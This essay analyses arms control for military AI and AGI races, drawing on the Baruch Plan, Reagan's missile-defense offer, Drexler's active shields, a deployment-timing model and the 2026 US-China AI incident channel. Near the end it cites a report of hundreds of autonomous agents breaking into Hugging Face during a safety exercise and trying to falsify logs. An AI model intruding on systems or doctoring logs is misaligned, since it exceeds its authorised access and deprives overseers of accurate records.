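| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: states need intensive inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: states have reached almost no agreements |

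Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector would need to see the inner workings of a system to know what it was for, and the same algorithms might run a logistics network, a missile defense and a commercial product. They recommend that states regulate what others do with such technologies instead of what they own. But a state can then respond only after the damage is done, which would be too late if a breakthrough were decisive.

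Assemblers would probably be in the dead zone too. They would be developed from ordinary biochemistry and, as general-purpose manufacturing machines, would have uses everywhere. An inspector who saw how one worked might be able to go home and build one.

An agreement on AI would be easier to check if it limited computing power instead of military uses. Inspectors can count chips, and if a cap covered all large training runs, they would not have to distinguish military projects from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on tanks verifiable by banning all motor vehicles, but no government would have given up its trucks and cars for that. A cap on civilian AI would also be expensive, and increasingly so as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

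Researchers are now looking for an AI equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory. Baker and colleagues, for example, suggest monitoring devices attached to AI chips and security features inside them. Ideally, such a device would confirm that a data center was following the rules without revealing the model or the customers' data. Patell and Guest describe this kind of verification as an open technical problem. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes speeding up work on it to enable agreements between parties that distrust each other.

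Even a perfect device would leave physical risks. Inspectors who installed it would learn where a data center's power and cooling came in, which is what a saboteur needs to know. They might also copy the model, since a trained model is far easier to steal than a missile. The builder could reduce both risks by letting a neutral organization inspect instead, but each side would have to believe that the other had not recruited any of the organization's staff.

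### Inspections near the finish

Inspections may be most useful while both sides are far from success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adapts a method from finance for timing risky investments to model two states choosing when to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first takes most or all of the prize if the AGI works safely, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it goes wrong.

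Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and would otherwise do 100 of damage to each state. If the prize is worth *V* and the winner takes all of it, deploying first is worth 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, while letting the other state deploy first is worth −20. The expected damage of 20 is the same in both cases, so each state prefers to go first once *V* passes 12.5. But going first brings an expected gain only when *V* is above 37.5, so between those values each state would rush to deploy a system despite expecting a net loss. A bigger catastrophe would widen this range without making either state more willing to wait.

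Tan argues that reliable verification would ease the pressure early in such a race, because a leader that knew its rival was years from success could take its time over safety. Near the end, the same information could speed up the race, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy its own unsafe system first.

The equations have no variable for what each state knows about the other, so this conclusion comes from informal reasoning alongside the model. The model also assumes that one of the two states is about to deploy. If one state's waiting led the other to wait as well, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Still, the warning is consistent with Bas and Coe's separate finding that a rival able to watch every step has its strongest reason to attack when only one step remains. A state that was behind could bomb its rival's data centers instead of deploying its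 own system.

Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, if whoever came second were guaranteed 40 percent, the point at which states rush would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, where deployment would benefit the two of them together. But the winner would have to hand over the share after it had won, and a state with a decisive advantage could break that promise. The other state would be safer if it already had its share when the technology arrived.

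### Building the technology together

Joint development would give the rival a share in the technology. Drexler thought it might be no harder for the democracies and the Soviet bloc to negotiate than arms control. Arms control inspectors have to establish that nothing forbidden is happening anywhere, whereas partners in a joint laboratory would see the most advanced work every day. A partner could still run a secret project, but it would have to beat a joint effort with more scientists and money.

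A partner could also use everything the joint effort discovered. If it left just before the end, it would start level with the other partner and might need only a small lead. If machines could copy themselves as quickly as Gubrud suggested, a lead of a few hours might be enough.

Drexler himself objected that two equals with such weapons could still each fear that the other would strike first, like his frightened gunmen. Joint development removes a rival's reason for a preventive attack, because the rival no longer expects to fall behind. But it may give both sides a reason for a preemptive attack, because they would acquire the weapons at the same time, before either had time to build defenses. He therefore wanted cooperation to produce defenses as well as knowledge.

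### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented the plan to the United Nations. It drew on a report by a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer.

The committee doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programs. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Engineers who did the work would notice trouble sooner than visiting inspectors, and no country could claim an innocent reason for running a dangerous plant of its own. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could start from roughly the same position with the plants on theirs, and it would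 be perhaps a year before anyone had many bombs.

Baruch added that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stockpile only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Controls would come afterward, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

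Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its work while the United States still had bombs. American planners would also have learned much of what they needed to know about Soviet targets from a survey of Soviet uranium. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union had a secret program, which it did. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

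A different timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program the previous August and seems to have been determined to get his own bomb. The United States would have kept the knowledge of how to make weapons even after scrapping them, while Stalin would have had only the authority's plants to rely on.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defenses

Forty years later, Reagan promised to share missile defense technology that did not yet exist. He raised the idea soon after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, and in July 1986 he wrote to Gorbachev proposing a treaty that would commit both countries to share the benefits of missile defense if they eliminated their ballistic missiles. At Reykjavík that October, Gorbachev told him he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, automatic machine tools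 or dairy machinery.

Gorbachev's comparison was a good one, because American export controls covered technologies much less important than a missile shield. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, long before there was anything to share, so a later president would have had to honor the promise when breaking it was most tempting. A country that knew exactly how a shield worked would also be better able to defeat it, so American officials had reason to resist sharing it even if they trusted Gorbachev.

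Reagan seems to have meant the offer sincerely, but it would have had no effect until after the American breakthrough. Baruch's plan had a similar weakness, since the United States would have given up its advantage last. Drexler's suggestion that the democracies invite Soviet scientists to take part was better timed, because nobody yet had an assembler to surrender or withhold. A partner that had worked on the project from the start would also keep its knowledge after a new president took office.

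### How an active shield would work

Soldiers who can defend a country can also attack its neighbors, so even a sincere defensive effort may frighten those neighbors. Drexler thought automation could change this through an active shield, which would sense events, assess them against fixed criteria and act without waiting for an order.

Drexler's example was a system in space that would fire only at massed missiles. Its owner could not use it to stop another country from launching satellites, because it would not fire at anything so small. Its designers could even make it unable to distinguish one country's missiles from another's. He compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which obstructs an attack from either side.

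Suppose a missile defense system ignores any launch of fewer than 100 missiles. It would break up a first strike of 1,000. But if its owner attacked by some other means and left the rival with 50 missiles, all 50 could get through. By the standard in Churchill's letter to Eisenhower, that would be far more than enough to deter the attack. A defense that works only against massed launches may therefore protect its owner without freeing it to start a war. The Soviet objection to Reagan's program was that it would free the United States to start one.

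But the rival could get around the shield by launching 99 missiles at a time, and the owner would then want to lower the threshold. At a threshold of one missile, the active shield would become the defense that alarmed Gorbachev. Its sensors and interceptors would be much the same at either setting, so the change might require only new software, and the rival would have to keep inspecting that software. Knowing what the system does might be enough to defeat it, so Drexler's answer that this is different from knowing how to build it doesn't help much here.

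A shield against hostile replicators would need machines about as small and numerous as the attackers, and only assemblers could make such machines. The program would therefore have to produce the feared technology before the protection. It would look to outsiders like a program to build an arsenal, and for some time it would give the builder the same abilities. The plan for a shield would reduce *t* only if the rival believed the builder would make the shield first.

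### What a rival would need to check

Patell and Guest apply Drexler's idea of an active shield to weapons that the United States might design with powerful AI. A weapon that could fire only in response to aggression could not begin a war, so a rival would not have to trust its owners. They point out that the United States already puts locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. Those locks restrain individual officers, though, while an active shield would have to restrain the whole government.

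For active shields to reassure a rival, several conditions would have to hold:

- The rival could confirm that the constraints were real and that the owner couldn't remove them.
- It could also confirm that the owner was not building replacements without them.
- Constrained weapons made up a large part of the owner's arsenal.
- Neither side could deceive the system about whether an attack was under way.

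The rule about replacements is especially demanding, because a rival that could rule out every hidden weapons program would need shields much less. The condition on the size of the constrained arsenal would apply even to a state with flawless shields. The United States would presumably keep thousands of ordinary weapons for many years, and a rival would worry about those instead.

The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest add that each government would favor criteria it privately knew how to fool, which would complicate any negotiation. They think simpler constraints would be easier to agree on. For example, a weapon that shuts down outside a certain area only has to detect its location, not who started a war.

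Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. A missile with that restriction could not retaliate either, so a government would hardly accept it for its nuclear deterrent. A geographic limit makes more sense for interceptors and drones that defend a country's own territory. Patell and Guest also note, citing correspondence with Drexler, that a shield need not be perfect to be useful. A shield would help if it probably worked for defense and probably failed for attack.

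### Riding out the transition

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and would not have to wait for new kinds of weapons. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. A country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack does not have to launch its missiles at the first warning, and its enemy gains little by striking first. Similarly, a country whose AI systems and armed forces could keep working through an AI-enabled attack would have less reason to act on a rumor of a foreign breakthrough.

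Frelinger and Mueller worry mainly about the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief makes an all-out race look worthwhile.

Resilience could also make the rival less fearful, if the rival has it too. In the earlier case, the rival's *t* was 56 percent, well past the threshold for war. If a hardened command network and better-hidden missiles convinced the rival that a breakthrough had only a 70 percent chance of being decisive, *t* would fall to 39 percent. The rival could make these changes without trusting the builder. The builder would have to tolerate them, even though they would reduce its future power.

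The builder's resilience is less clearly reassuring to a rival. Backup power for data centers threatens nobody, but the strategy also includes preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A defense that can stop those weapons might also stop the rival's retaliation, which is a good reason to pair resilience with restraint, as Mazarr does in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

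### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government announced the same arrangements but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, and neither passage mentions inspections or limits on development.

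Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would exchange. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

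A working communication channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If agents like these had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for the start of an attack. A quick call from Washington would have helped if Beijing had believed the explanation.

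The channel would do much less to reduce a preventive motive. A rival that fears what the builder will be able to do in three years gains little from hearing about accidents today. The channel also faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a useful incident report might reveal what an unreleased system can do. Triolo expects that how long the arrangement lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could build some confidence.
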